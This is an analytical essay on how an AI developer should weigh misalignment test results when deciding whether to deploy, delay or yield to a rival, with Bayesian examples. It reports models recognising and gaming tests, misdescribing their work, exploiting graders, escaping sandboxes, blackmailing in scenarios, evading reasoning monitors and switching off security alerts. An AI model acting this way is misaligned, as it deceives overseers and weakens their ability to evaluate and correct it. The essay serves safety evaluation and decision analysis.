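A careful company can still build a dangerous system. A developer considering whether to yield has usually just found a problem in its own system, and a good overall record doesn't make that system less dangerous. If a single failure is enough to cause a catastrophe, deploying a second dangerous system adds to the risk, even when a competitor has already deployed the first one recklessly.

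A developer may also be wrong about which developer is careless. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) applies the unilateralist's curse to AI. Developers who are all trying to act responsibly will still disagree about what is safe, and the least cautious of them determines what happens. This partly supports Anthropic, since one company's restraint can't stop the others. But if five developers had the same evidence and four would hold back, the fifth would be the least cautious, however strong its reputation for safety.

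Anthropic's other concern is the loss of safety research on frontier systems. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that such systems help with this research, as objects of study and research assistants. They reply that much safety research is about finding out when a system is too dangerous to develop or deploy, which is of little use to a developer that can't hold a system back no matter what it finds. A developer that has stopped can also keep studying the system it shelved. That system will remain close to the frontier for some months, so the loss to research is small at first and grows as the stop continues.

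### Would the developer lose its influence?

A leading company can also change how others behave. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar safety frameworks within a few months of Anthropic's first one. It adds that the principles behind these frameworks helped inform early AI policy, and that California, New York and the European Union have since begun requiring developers to publish such frameworks. In September 2026, Amodei said Anthropic would give independent evaluators the same access as employees, and Altman responded that OpenAI would do the same, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*.

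This evidence suggests that Anthropic has had some influence, although the company is describing its own achievements and doesn't separate its effect on rivals from the other pressures on them. The evidence that a developer has to be first is weaker. By most accounts, Anthropic was still behind OpenAI when it published its original framework, and the others copied it anyway. Anthropic did need to be a serious competitor, so a company that yielded and then lost that position would probably lose its influence too. A company that yielded on a single system but kept its customers and researchers might lose little.

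A developer's example can also make others more or less cautious. If companies copy each other's safety measures, they may also copy each other's reasons for going ahead. A company that deployed a system it knew to be badly misaligned, to preserve its influence over safety, would show others that a bad test result need not stop them. Yielding would set the opposite example, and others might take it more seriously because the developer would be giving up far more. Nobody knows whether they would follow it, because no leading developer has yielded.

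### Would power become more concentrated?

When one developer yields, the remaining ones gain power. If only two were at the frontier, yielding would leave one company in control of the most capable AI. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that Amodei, in a January 2026 essay, ranked AI companies as the next tier of risk after authoritarian governments. He pointed out that the companies control large data centres, have the greatest expertise in using their models, and in some cases could influence tens or hundreds of millions of users.

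Alignment doesn't remove this danger, since the developers might intend to seize power. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum treat the catastrophic misuse of aligned AGI as a separate risk from misalignment. A developer comparing itself with a rival should therefore ask who would control the rival's system as well as whether the system is safe. It can include its answer in the premium.

The same argument applies to the developer, however. If being first concentrates power, a developer that goes ahead concentrates it in its own hands, and outsiders have little reason to accept its assurance that it should hold that power. Rendall and colleagues make this point about countries, writing that an American monopoly on superintelligence could empower dictators inside the United States. The fear of concentrated power is a reason to want several capable developers and outside limits on all of them, but it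 doesn't show that any particular one should be in front.

A developer can also yield without leaving the market. If it shelves its newest system but keeps selling older ones, its rival will still face competition for most customers, though not for those who need the most advanced system. This helps less the more the newest system can do that older ones can't, and hardly at all if whoever deploys first determines the outcome.

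### Would an authoritarian state win?

Amodei wrote in September 2026 that not building AI either deprives humanity of its benefits or "simply places AI in the hands of authoritarian powers". In its scenarios for 2028, Anthropic argues that democracies must lead in AI to shape its rules. It adds that they mainly need to avoid squandering their advantage, including a substantial lead in computing power. American developers and policymakers also fear that slowing down alone would give China the lead, according to Axios.

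When a single American company yields, whether the outcome is safer depends largely on which competitor is next in line. Its closest rivals are also American, so one of them would probably go first. Fear of China is a reason against all the American companies stopping together, or against the last one stopping after the others have, but it matters much less to whether OpenAI should yield to Anthropic, or Anthropic to OpenAI. A long stop could still help Chinese developers somewhat if it caused the remaining American companies to slow down, but that slowdown would also be the main benefit of yielding.

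Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a more sophisticated version of the argument in 2024. He argued that the United States should compete hard so that it could later "cash in" part of its lead to get safety right. Rendall and colleagues object that he assumed the United States could reach superintelligence without China starting a war to prevent it, and that the American government would treat safety as an important goal. A simpler objection is that a lead makes the world safer only if the leader eventually gives some of it up. A developer that finds its system misaligned and still refuses to slow down is not using its lead for the purpose Aschenbrenner intended.

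Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum go further, arguing that racing is against a country's own interest. They start from the usual view of the race, in which each side scores 3 if neither races and 2 if both do. If only one side races, it scores 4 and the other scores 0. Racing is then better whatever the opponent does. They change two of these scores. If both sides race, each gets 1 instead of 2, because hurried development makes several kinds of catastrophe more likely, including nuclear war. A lone racer gets 3 instead of 4, because winning might not bring domination. With these scores, a country gains nothing by racing if its opponent holds back.

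This case for holding back is weaker than it first appears, because under the revised scores racing still brings 1 rather than 0 against an opponent that races, and does no worse than holding back against one that doesn't. A country that couldn't influence its opponent would do at least as well by racing. The paper warns against relying on the exact numbers, and it sets aside the possibility that human extinction would be far worse than losing to a rival. If that possibility lowered the score for mutual racing below 0, holding back would be the better choice even against an opponent that raced.

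Their case therefore depends mainly on the claim that deterrence and cooperation can change whether an opponent races. They take no position on how to respond to an opponent that is certain to race regardless, because they consider such certainty unrealistic. They add that a country that races may convince its opponent that it has to race too.

Rendall and colleagues, two of whom wrote the earlier paper, found in 2026 that China was still not obviously behaving as if it were trying to reach superintelligence first. They add that the United States has not raced consistently either, since it has allowed Nvidia to sell some advanced chips to China. But their evidence about China comes largely from public statements and behaviour, which might not reveal a secret programme.

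The argument is harder to apply to companies. A company can't threaten a competitor with sanctions or negotiate a treaty, so if it yields, it has to rely on its rival choosing to slow down. The leading American developers are also competing with one another, whatever China is doing. *Racing to Ruin*, by Fudenberg and Koh, analyses how firms behave when they believe a rival may never stop.

Alex Zhao, a research scientist at OpenAI, compared the AI race to the Manhattan Project and warned that the fear of falling behind could lead governments to tolerate catastrophic risks, Axios reports. The rule shows how the same fear could affect a developer. If a developer feared its rival enough to raise its premium from 5 points to 20, its threshold in the first example would rise from 25.4% to 40.4%. It would then be prepared to deploy a system with a 40% chance of causing a catastrophe, despite having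 learned nothing new about how safe either system was.

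## How should evidence of misalignment set the threshold?

A developer that tests its own system learns about its own risk and often about its rival's. A bad result, like those that led OpenAI to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, can therefore change both sides of the rule for yielding. The size of the change depends on how well the test separates misaligned systems from aligned ones and on how similar the two developers' methods are.

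### How far one result should move an estimate

Bayes' rule is the standard way to revise an estimate when new evidence arrives. In terms of odds, it is:

odds after the result = odds before the result × likelihood ratio

Odds compare the chance that something is true with the chance that it is false, so a 10% chance means odds of 1 to 9. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable a result is if the system is misaligned than if it is aligned. A ratio of 4 multiplies the odds of misalignment by 4, while a ratio of 1 leaves them unchanged, so the result provides no evidence either way.

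This example uses invented numbers and assumes that deploying a misaligned system is always catastrophic, so the chance of misalignment is also the developer's own risk. Alder, the leading developer in the earlier cases, thinks there is a 10% chance that its new system is misaligned. Its test flags 80% of misaligned systems and 20% of aligned ones, and it flags this system. The likelihood ratio is 80 ÷ 20, or 4, so the odds of misalignment rise from 1:9 to 4:9, which is a 4 in 13 chance, or about 31%.

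A flagged system like Alder's is more likely to be aligned than misaligned, even though the test catches 80% of misaligned systems, because aligned systems are much more common. Out of 1,000 such systems, 100 would be misaligned and the test would flag 80 of them. It would also flag 180 of the 900 aligned systems, so only 80 of the 260 flagged systems would be misaligned.

Alder could then run another test of the same quality. A second flag would raise the estimate to 64%, and a pass would bring it back to 10%. These figures hold only if the tests go wrong for different reasons. If both use the same unrealistic simulation of an office, the second result adds little to the first.

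### When developers share their methods

Suppose there is a 20% chance that the training methods Alder and Birch share are flawed. If they are, each company's system has a 50% chance of being misaligned, and otherwise neither system is misaligned. Each system therefore starts with a 10% risk of misalignment.

If the methods are flawed, the test will flag Alder's system half the time (0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 20%). If they are sound, it will flag the system 20% of the time. A flag is 2.5 times as likely if the methods are flawed, so a flag raises the chance that they are flawed from 20% to 38%. Birch's risk is half that, or 19%, even though nobody has tested Birch's system.

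Alder can now apply the rule for yielding, using the same figures as before: an 80% chance that the rival deploys, a 2% risk if nobody does, and a 5-point premium for going first. It can't repair the fault before its lead runs out. The table compares the situation before the test with three possible meanings of the flag.

| Situation | Alder's risk | Birch's risk | Threshold for yielding | Better choice |
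|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the test | 10% | 10% | 13.4% | Go on |
| After the flag, if the fault is Alder's alone | 30.8% | 10% | 13.4% | Yield |
| After the flag, with partly shared risk as above | 30.8% | 19.2% | 20.8% | Yield |
| After the flag, if both systems are misaligned or neither is | 30.8% | 30.8% | 30.0% | Almost a tie |

Alder's own system looks equally dangerous in all three cases after the flag, but the argument for yielding weakens as the two systems have more in common. If either both systems are misaligned or neither is, yielding still leaves a 25% chance of catastrophe, because Birch will probably deploy a system with the same fault. If both companies stopped, the risk would be 2%. Evidence specific to a developer's own system therefore supports yielding, while evidence against methods that everyone uses supports stopping together.

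Alder also has a reason to show Birch the result. Birch doesn't know that its risk has nearly doubled, and if it took the finding seriously, it might repair its system or wait. Alder gives up far less by sharing the result than by yielding, although sharing might help Birch improve its product.

Engineers can sometimes tell whether a fault is shared by tracing its cause. It probably is if it comes from a standard training technique, and probably isn't if it comes from one company's training data. They can also run the same test on both systems. If the test flagged Birch's system too, the estimated risk for each would rise to 49%. If Birch's system passed, its risk would drop to 6%, and Alder's would fall from 31% to 22% because the methods would look sounder. Anthropic and OpenAI have already run their alignment tests on each other's leading public models, and Anthropic reports that OpenAI's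 results helped it learn about the limitations of its own models.

### How weak tests blunt the rule

With the test above, a pass would lower Alder's estimate from 10% to 2.7%. But a misaligned system might behave better when it detects a test. If the test flags such a system 30% of the time, a pass lowers the estimate only to 8.9%. A test can also wrongly flag aligned systems. The table shows the effects of both faults, with the risk still partly shared between Alder and Birch.

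| Quality of the test | Alder's risk after a pass | Alder's risk after a flag | Threshold after a flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flags 80% of misaligned and 20% of aligned systems | 2.7% | 30.8% | 20.8% |
| Flags 30% of misaligned systems, because they hide | 8.9% | 14.3% | 14.9% |
| Flags 50% of aligned systems, because the test misleads them | 4.3% | 15.1% | 15.2% |

If either of the weaker tests flags its system, Alder should still go ahead, though only by a narrow margin. The system is no safer than before, but a poor test gives a developer too little evidence to change its plans.

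Rare misbehaviour is hard to rule out even if the system never detects a test. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) compares a system that does harm in one response in 1,000 with a safer one that does so in one in 2,000. If a developer tries 520 prompts and sees no harm, the more dangerous system is 0.77 times as likely as the safer one to have produced that result, which would lower Alder's 10% estimate only to 7.9%. If the rates were one in 100 and one in 200, the same result would lower it to 0.8%. At those higher rates, even one failure in 520 prompts would lower the estimate from 10% to about 1.6%, because the more dangerous system would be expected to produce about five.

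Kaur calculates that if a dangerous system fails less than about 1.4 times in 100,000 prompts, a test of 100,000 prompts without a failure could not halve the odds that the system is dangerous. A company that runs a million tasks a day would still see several failures daily. For faults this rare, she argues, developers should look for other kinds of evidence instead of asking for larger sets of prompts.

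A test that better separates dangerous systems from safe ones is more useful than a longer test. Kaur gives the example of a red-team campaign, in which testers actively try to provoke harm, that succeeds against 90% of dangerous systems and 10% of safe ones. One failed campaign would cut Alder's estimate from 10% to 1.2%. If the campaign instead succeeded against 85% of safe systems, and still 90% of dangerous ones, five failures would be weaker evidence than one failure in the first case. Testers often report only how often their attacks work, which isn't enough to tell the two cases apart.

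Her figures assume that the trials are roughly independent of each other. If a system adopts a single policy whenever it infers that someone is testing it, a thousand passes may provide little more evidence than one.

### Systems that recognise tests

Evaluation awareness is a system's ability to recognise that it is being tested. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, found that every model in its evaluation could reliably tell test scenarios from real use when asked. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that every model studied represents the difference internally, in at least some layers of the network. *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Neo Research found the same ability in the Chinese models Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, so a rival's clean record is open to the same doubt as a developer's own.

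The newest systems show more evaluation awareness than their predecessors. Thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that OpenAI saw more signs of it in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, two versions of one model, expressed suspicion that they were being tested more often than any other recent Claude model. Anthropic says this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* describes an outside evaluator that refused to issue an alignment assessment of a frontier model because the model so often remarked that it was in a test. In effect, the evaluator decided that its likelihood ratios were too close to 1 to support an assessment.

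The threshold should depend on how much recognising a test changes a system's behaviour, and in which direction. *EvalDetectBench* (2026), which introduces a benchmark for evaluation awareness, says that a system might behave well because it recognises a test, or badly because it has detected that its actions in a simulation have no consequences.

Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports that OpenAI researchers Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen tested whether six models respected warnings, then compared the results with similar situations in anonymised records from Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. All six did worse in the test than in real use, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. The models' written reasoning included remarks about being in a test in 57.0% to 83.7% of test runs and 4.6% to 23.5% of real cases.

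The models' guesses about the test's purpose seem to have mattered most. Models succeeded 61.3% of the time when they correctly guessed that the test was about respecting warnings, but only 22.8% of the time when they guessed that it was about resisting malicious instructions. Hsu and Arnesen caution that they matched tests to real cases only roughly and that six models are a small sample.

*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a more worrying pattern from an informal experiment. Given a tempting shortcut, Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when a line at the start of the prompt described the environment as part of a benchmark. The same line barely affected the previous model, Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. The work took a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative. If the result held more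 widely, a test that Fable 5.2 recognised would understate its cheating almost fivefold.

According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), Knecht and colleagues concluded in 2026 that reasoning models hardly change their behaviour when they state that they are in a test. But a model may recognise a test without mentioning it, so this finding doesn't settle whether recognising a test changes what a model does.

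Since the results point in different directions, a developer can't apply a correction measured on someone else's model and has to measure the effect on its own model. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, criticizes Anthropic for not doing this for Mythos 5.2. Anthropic judged that awareness of a test had shaped a substantive choice in 43% of the transcripts from its automated audits, up from 32% to 36% for three earlier models. According to cheema, the company gave little or no estimate of whether this made the model look better or worse. In Alder's case, the effect determines whether a clean audit lowers the estimate to 2.7% or only to 8.9%.

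### Training a system to pass

If a developer tries to train away a fault and then checks the repair with the same test that found it, a pass is weaker evidence of alignment than it would have been before the training, because the system may have learned to pass the test without becoming aligned.

Suppose Alder retrains its flagged system, and this kind of retraining fixes half of all misaligned systems, so the risk that Alder's system is misaligned is now 15%. If the system then passes the test, the pass alone doesn't show whether the test still works as well as it did originally. If it does, the risk falls to about 4%. But if retraining has taught the systems it didn't fix to hide their misalignment, so that the test catches only 30% of them, the risk falls only to about 14%.

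Results from recent models show how hard it is to interpret an improvement. Help Net Security reports that Anthropic ran Mythos 5.2 through more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox (an isolated environment), and that the model could solve most of them only by escaping. It used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 21% for Mythos 5.1 and 39% for Mythos 5. This may well be a real improvement, but the models also grew more suspicious that they were being tested, and the escape rates alone can't show how much of the drop comes from better recognition of tests.

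peralice had a similar experience with Fable 5.2, which hardly cheated at all in most environments of a benchmark that the author is developing. At first the few remaining cases looked like errors by the grading software. In fact, the model had misdescribed its solutions, claiming to use slightly different numbers from those in its code. It also exploited flaws in an ordinary programming task. The author tentatively concludes that Fable 5.2 lies and exploits weak graders about as much as Opus 5.5 does, and that the great improvement was confined to a narrower kind of cheating.

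Developers can preserve some of a test's value by never training on it or using it to choose between versions of a system. They can also look for evidence outside tests. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes three sources: fixed tests, monitoring during training and deployment, and audits that search for failures. Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* reports that Anthropic has started building test scenarios from real internal transcripts and intends to keep parallel lines of argument in case realistic tests are not enough.

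These sources help most if they fail for different reasons, but they may fail for the same ones. Much monitoring relies on reading the reasoning that a model writes before it acts. According to thezvi, OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra is better than GPT-6 Astra at evading this kind of monitoring in some tests. A system that can both recognise a test and keep its intentions out of its written reasoning would weaken the evidence from both testing and monitoring.

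### Which findings should change a developer's mind?

In January 2025 the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt published a post titled *How will we update about scheming?* A scheming system performs well in training in order to gain power later. Tests are more likely to miss this kind of misaligned system than any other, so estimates of how likely scheming is rely heavily on theory.

Joe Carlsmith's report *Scheming AIs* (2023) puts the probability of scheming at 25% if developers use ordinary methods to train goal-directed systems that are sophisticated enough to scheme. A later post, *Thinking about reasoning models made me less worried about scheming*, lowers its estimate from about 25% to about 15% for the first AIs able to speed up alignment research tenfold. That changes the odds from 1:3 to 3:17, so all the evidence together had a likelihood ratio of about 0.5.

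The author's main evidence was that DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model that reasons at length before answering, showed no trace of scheming in its written reasoning during ordinary training. This was true even in a version whose developers put no pressure on that reasoning to look harmless, and even though R1 has learned a lot about how developers train AI and sometimes exploits flaws in its tasks. The author attributes this partly to the human text from which such models learn most of their information. People who try hard to solve mathematics problems are rarely plotting against anyone, and later training changes the model too little to overturn this pattern.

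A commenter replied that an experimental OpenAI model had reasoned explicitly and at great length about how its graders would reward it. The author answered that those examples came from environments that pushed the model towards breaking rules. Their disagreement was about a likelihood ratio, since misbehaviour is only weak evidence of misalignment if the environment would lead almost any model to misbehave. The author still considers 15% high, and supports a ban on developing superintelligence.

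A developer can apply the same reasoning to its own findings by asking how often an aligned system would have produced them. Infobae describes an OpenAI agent that switched off security alerts because it interpreted a user's instruction not to send Slack messages as applying to the alerts. An aligned system could easily make that mistake. OpenAI's auditing agents also caught models fabricating records without telling the user. An aligned system would rarely do that, so even one such case should raise the company's estimate of the probability of misalignment more than the Slack incident does.

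The pattern of failures can also matter more than their number. In the second version of Alder's case, retraining made failures much rarer, but the remaining ones occurred only when the system had no sign that anyone was watching. If 10% of misaligned systems would show this pattern and only 1% of aligned ones would, the likelihood ratio is 10, and Alder's estimate of the probability that its system is misaligned should rise from 10% to 53%. Its engineers would have thought the system much safer if they had considered only the failure rate.

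Findings about what a system can do should be treated separately from findings about what it does in normal use. A harmful output that testers can reproduce is strong evidence that the system can produce it, as Kaur points out, while a test that finds no harmful output is almost no evidence that it can't. But a system that testers can push into deception may never deceive anyone in normal use.

According to thezvi in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo Research's evaluators are working inside OpenAI for four months and will examine four claims that would justify a lower estimate. The claims are that training did not reward subversion, that strong tests do not elicit it, that models have not attempted it in internal use, and that monitors would detect the reasoning behind it. If monitors would miss that reasoning, a lack of known attempts is much less reassuring. UK AISI faced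 this difficulty when it found that neither Mythos Preview nor Opus 4.7 had spontaneously tried to sabotage safety research. It considered the result encouraging but warned that the models' awareness of the test might have affected it.

A developer also has to judge how much harm a fault could do. Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview would take misaligned actions to complete difficult tasks, and that earlier versions had in rare cases concealed what they did. The company still rated the overall risk as very low, though higher than for previous models, partly because it did not believe the model had dangerous, coherent goals. If only one misaligned deployment in ten led to catastrophe, Alder's risk after the flag would be 3.1% and its threshold for yielding would be 6.9%, so it should not yield. A developer that assumes such a low rate needs evidence for it too, and should assume a higher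 rate as systems become more capable.

### Why delay has a lower threshold

A developer gives up less by delaying its system than by letting a competitor go first, so delay is worthwhile at a lower risk of misalignment. If the delay is shorter than the developer's lead, no competitor goes first.

Suppose three weeks of retraining would halve the risk from Alder's system, and Alder considers the lost time as bad as 2 percentage points of risk. The threshold for delay is then 4%, because above that level, retraining removes more than 2 points of risk. With Alder's other numbers, the threshold for yielding was 13.4% before the test, and it would be 5.4% even if Birch's system were perfectly safe. At its original estimate of 10%, Alder should therefore delay but not yield. After a clean pass, its estimate would be 2.7% and it could proceed without delay. If Alder thought a misaligned system would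 have hidden its misalignment from the test, its estimate after a clean pass would be 8.9% and it should still delay.

After a flag, Alder should try a repair before considering yielding. If retraining really halved the risk, from 31% to about 15%, Alder would be back below its 20.8% threshold. But 15% is still far too high by any sensible absolute standard, and most of Alder's five-month lead would remain, so it should keep repairing and testing until the repairs stop helping or the lead runs out. Only then should it choose between deploying and yielding.

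### Fixing the threshold in advance

A developer under pressure can persuade itself not to yield without any new evidence about its system. After the flag, Alder's risk is 10 points above its threshold. Alder could close that gap by raising its estimate of the value of going first from 5 points to 15. It could also decide that its test gives false alarms for half of all aligned systems, which would make continuing marginally better than yielding. The second argument may be correct, and OpenAI's finding that models did worse in a test than in real use gives it some support. But a developer that questions its tests only when the results are bad will underestimate its risk over time.

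The best protection is for the developer to write down its numbers before running the test, including its starting estimate, the test's expected error rates, its estimate of the rival's risk and the premium for going first. If the developer later finds a mistake in the test, it can correct the error rates and run a new test, but it shouldn't reinterpret the old result in its own favour.

IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* explains that developers' published frameworks link decisions to test-based thresholds. In practice, the companies still use a lot of judgement. According to thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6*, when Anthropic's tests could no longer rule out that the model needed a higher level of protection for its ability to do AI research, the company went ahead after surveying its own employees. Those employees knew the model well, but they worked for the company that wanted to release it.

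The same critic, thezvi, raised a similar objection in November 2026, when Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed one of its thresholds for AI autonomy. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* objects that METR had just estimated that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research and development by a factor of about 1.9, and perhaps as much as 3. The estimate was for a different internal model, although thezvi considers the two reasonably close in capability. On biological risk, thezvi agreed with Anthropic's decision but asked what result would have triggered the threshold. If nobody can answer that in advance, outsiders can't tell whether the model stayed below the threshold or the company moved it.

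There are good reasons to keep some judgement rather than rely entirely on a fixed threshold. thezvi accepts that Anthropic's informal approach leads to good decisions most of the time. Tests can also become outdated. OpenAI warns that a simulation that seems realistic to one generation of models may look artificial to the next. A new model might then pass a threshold set on the old test just because it recognised the simulation. A published pass mark also gives engineers a target to train towards.

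Another problem with a fixed threshold for yielding is that the right level depends on the rival's risk. Suppose Alder had resolved, when both companies' risks were 10%, to yield if its own rose above 15%. If a flag then exposed a fault in both systems that pushed both risks above 15%, Alder would have to yield to a company whose system was just as dangerous. The right threshold for delay depends much less on what the rival is building. It therefore makes sense for a developer to fix a number for delay but, for yielding, to commit in advance to a formula that uses the latest evidence of the rival's risk.

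## How can a developer tell whether its rival's system is safer?

A developer usually can't tell with much confidence. It can test a rival's public models, but the decision to hold back depends on the rival's next system, which outsiders often can't examine. The developer also knows its own system's faults far better than its rival's, so its own system tends to look worse. Two companies can reduce this imbalance by testing each other's models. A rival's decisions to deploy or stop are also some evidence.

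### What Anthropic and OpenAI found in each other's models

In summer 2025, Anthropic ran its internal alignment tests on four OpenAI models (GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini), and OpenAI ran its own tests on Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Each company relaxed some of the safety filters around its models so that the other could complete its tests. The results therefore describe the models themselves, not products such as ChatGPT, which can have extra protections.

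*Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava et al., 2025) describes Anthropic's half of the exercise. A version of Claude Opus 4 played the user in about 1,000 conversations of 32 turns and another 250 of 80 turns. Claude Opus 4 also scored the conversations, usually without being told which model it was judging. No model was egregiously misaligned, and o3 did as well as or better than Anthropic's own models overall. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 often helped with clearly harmful requests, such as planning an attack on a sporting event. Every model except o3 showed some sycophancy (agreeing with users too readily), and the worst cases involved encouraging apparent delusions.

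In its half, OpenAI (2025) found that the Claude models were slightly better than o3 at keeping to their standing instructions when a user pushed against them. They also refused to answer up to 70% of the questions in tests of factual accuracy, which limited their false statements but made them less useful. OpenAI and Apollo Research built 13 simulated tasks to look for scheming, including one in which a model could falsely claim to have finished an impossible programming job. OpenAI ran each task 100 times. Sonnet 4 and o3 schemed least, while Opus 4 and o4-mini schemed more.

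| Test, and who ran it | Result | What limits the comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse (Anthropic) | GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 cooperated most, while o3 and Sonnet 4 were more cautious | Filters in the finished products might block the same requests |
| Blackmail (Anthropic) | o3 blackmailed someone in 9% of runs and o4-mini in 1% | Anthropic had to alter the scenarios for these two models |
| Hidden sabotage (Anthropic) | Claude models succeeded more often | Most of the gap reflected general skill with Anthropic's testing set-up |
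| Jailbreaks, or tricks to get round a model's refusals (OpenAI) | Claude models scored slightly below o3 and o4-mini on the main benchmark | Errors by the automatic grader explained most of the gap |
| Scheming (OpenAI) | Almost no difference between the companies | OpenAI had developed nearly all the tasks against its own smaller models |

In the scheming tests, models from the same company differed more from each other than the two companies differed overall. That is a problem for a developer deciding whether to let a rival go first, because it hasn't seen the rival's next system. In 2025, someone who knew only that OpenAI had built a model could not have guessed whether it would behave like o3 or o4-mini.

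### Why the scores don't rank the companies

Both companies warned against treating the results as an exact comparison. Anthropic had built its testing software for Claude, and GPT-4o and o3 made clear mistakes with its tools in about 6% of conversations. Anthropic also left out o3-pro, OpenAI's flagship reasoning model, because it didn't work with that software.

Tests can also be unfair to the company that wrote them. OpenAI's testers found some of their prompts by attacking particular OpenAI models, then used the same prompts on Claude. Prompts that defeat one model often fail against another, and Claude may have had weaknesses that nobody at OpenAI had looked for.

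A model's overall score also depends on the mix of scenarios. Anthropic's simulated conversations started from 250 prompts, which Bowman and colleagues call a "fairly arbitrary" set. They say the absolute scores mean nothing, although clear differences between models usually reflect real differences in behaviour. Suppose one model misbehaves in 10% of misuse scenarios and 2% of deception scenarios, and another in 4% and 6%. If four-fifths of the scenarios are about misuse, the first model's overall rate is 8.4% and the second's is 4.4%. If four-fifths are about deception, the first model looks better, at 3.6% against 5.6%.

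Anthropic's results also changed when it changed its method. It ran a different automated investigator 50 times on each model and let the investigator choose its own lines of attack. This time o3 did no better than the Claude 4 models.

A low rate of one fault can also mislead a developer, because the model may have other faults. In the blackmail scenarios, models that didn't blackmail anyone often misbehaved in some other way, and o3 sometimes made up facts that served its own interests. Bowman and colleagues think such scenarios can prove that a model is willing to misbehave but are a poor way to compare how misaligned models are.

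The exercise supports narrow claims, such as that GPT-4.1 was more willing than Sonnet 4 to help with violent crime when some filters were relaxed. It can't support the claim that one company's next system will be safer. OpenAI had already released GPT-5 by the time the results came out.

### Outside evaluators and published risk estimates

An independent evaluator could avoid some of these problems by testing several developers' unreleased systems with the same methods, access and effort. After the exercise, OpenAI said that more standardised testing tools would make later rounds easier. It also said that independent evaluators, such as the American and British government institutes, were particularly valuable for this.

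The two institutes had already tested OpenAI's o1 together before its release in December 2024, according to NIST, the American standards agency. Their separate but complementary tests measured what o1 could do, not how well aligned it was. To compare o1 with a rival's system, the institutes would also have needed to run the same tests on that system.

Developers sometimes publish estimates of their own risk. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner et al., 2025) concluded that there was a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk of Anthropic's deployed models acting on their own in ways that contributed substantially to a later catastrophe. METR reviewed the report independently. But the report covers only one developer, and "very low" might mean one in 1,000 at one company and one in 100,000 at another.

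Rankings of companies by their safety policies don't measure how safe their systems are, because a company with excellent policies can still build a misaligned system. The rankings may help a developer judge whether its rival would slow down or make repairs if it found a fault, which is another part of the rule for yielding.

### The developer that looks harder finds more

Suppose two developers, Alder and Birch, have each built a system with 20 serious faults. Alder's testers find and report 12 of them, while Birch's find and report three. Going by the reports, Birch's system looks four times as safe. But if each company repairs the faults it found, Alder's system will have eight left and Birch's will have 17, so Alder would be making a bad mistake if it let Birch go first because of the reports.

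The remedy is to treat a clean report from a careless tester as weak evidence. In the earlier example, Alder and Birch share some of their methods, and a test flags Alder's system. Now suppose that Birch says its own system has passed its tests, and that retraining halves Alder's risk. Whether Alder should expect Birch's system to be safer than its own then depends on how good Birch's tests were. In the table, a weak test flags 30% of misaligned systems and 5% of aligned ones.

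| Birch's testing | Alder's risk after retraining | Birch's risk | Threshold for yielding | Should Alder yield? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A pass on a test as good as Alder's | 11.2% | 5.6% | 9.9% | Yes |
| A pass on a weak test | 14.1% | 14.9% | 17.3% | No |
| No test | 15.4% | 19.2% | 20.8% | No |

If Alder trusted the weak pass, it would let a system slightly more dangerous than its own go first. A "no" in the last column still means that Alder makes more repairs instead of deploying while its lead lasts.

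To use this reasoning, Alder needs to know how hard Birch looked for faults. It could ask how many people tested the system, for how long and with what access, and what kinds of fault they could have missed. A better check would be to give both teams a model with planted faults and count how many each finds. Cross-evaluation also helps, because the same people test both systems. Even then, testers know their own company's models better. Anthropic cited its greater access to Claude and greater experience with it as reasons for not making precise comparisons.

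The asymmetry could also discourage testing. If companies yielded to whichever of them reported the fewest faults, the easiest way for a company to go first would be to stop looking for faults in its own system.

### What a rival's decision to deploy reveals

A rival that deploys presumably thinks its system is safe enough, but this is weaker evidence than it seems. Suppose five developers each have to judge whether a training method that they all use is safe. It is unsafe, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least one developer goes ahead is:

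1 − (1 − 0.1)^5 = 41%

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) calls this problem, which Rendall and colleagues raised about AI developers, the unilateralist's curse. It gets worse as more members of a group are able to act alone. But if the five developers all relied on the same test, it would mislead either all of them or none, and the chance of a mistake would be only 10%.

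The curse weakens the evidence Alder gets from a rival's deployment. Suppose each developer would also have a 90% chance of approving the method if it were safe. If Alder picks one rival in advance and learns that it has approved the method, the likelihood ratio in favour of safety is 9 (90% ÷ 10%). If Alder learns only that at least one of the five has approved it, the ratio is about 2.4, because that would happen 41% of the time even if the method were unsafe. The company that goes first tends to be one of the more optimistic, so its confidence is a poor reason to yield to it.

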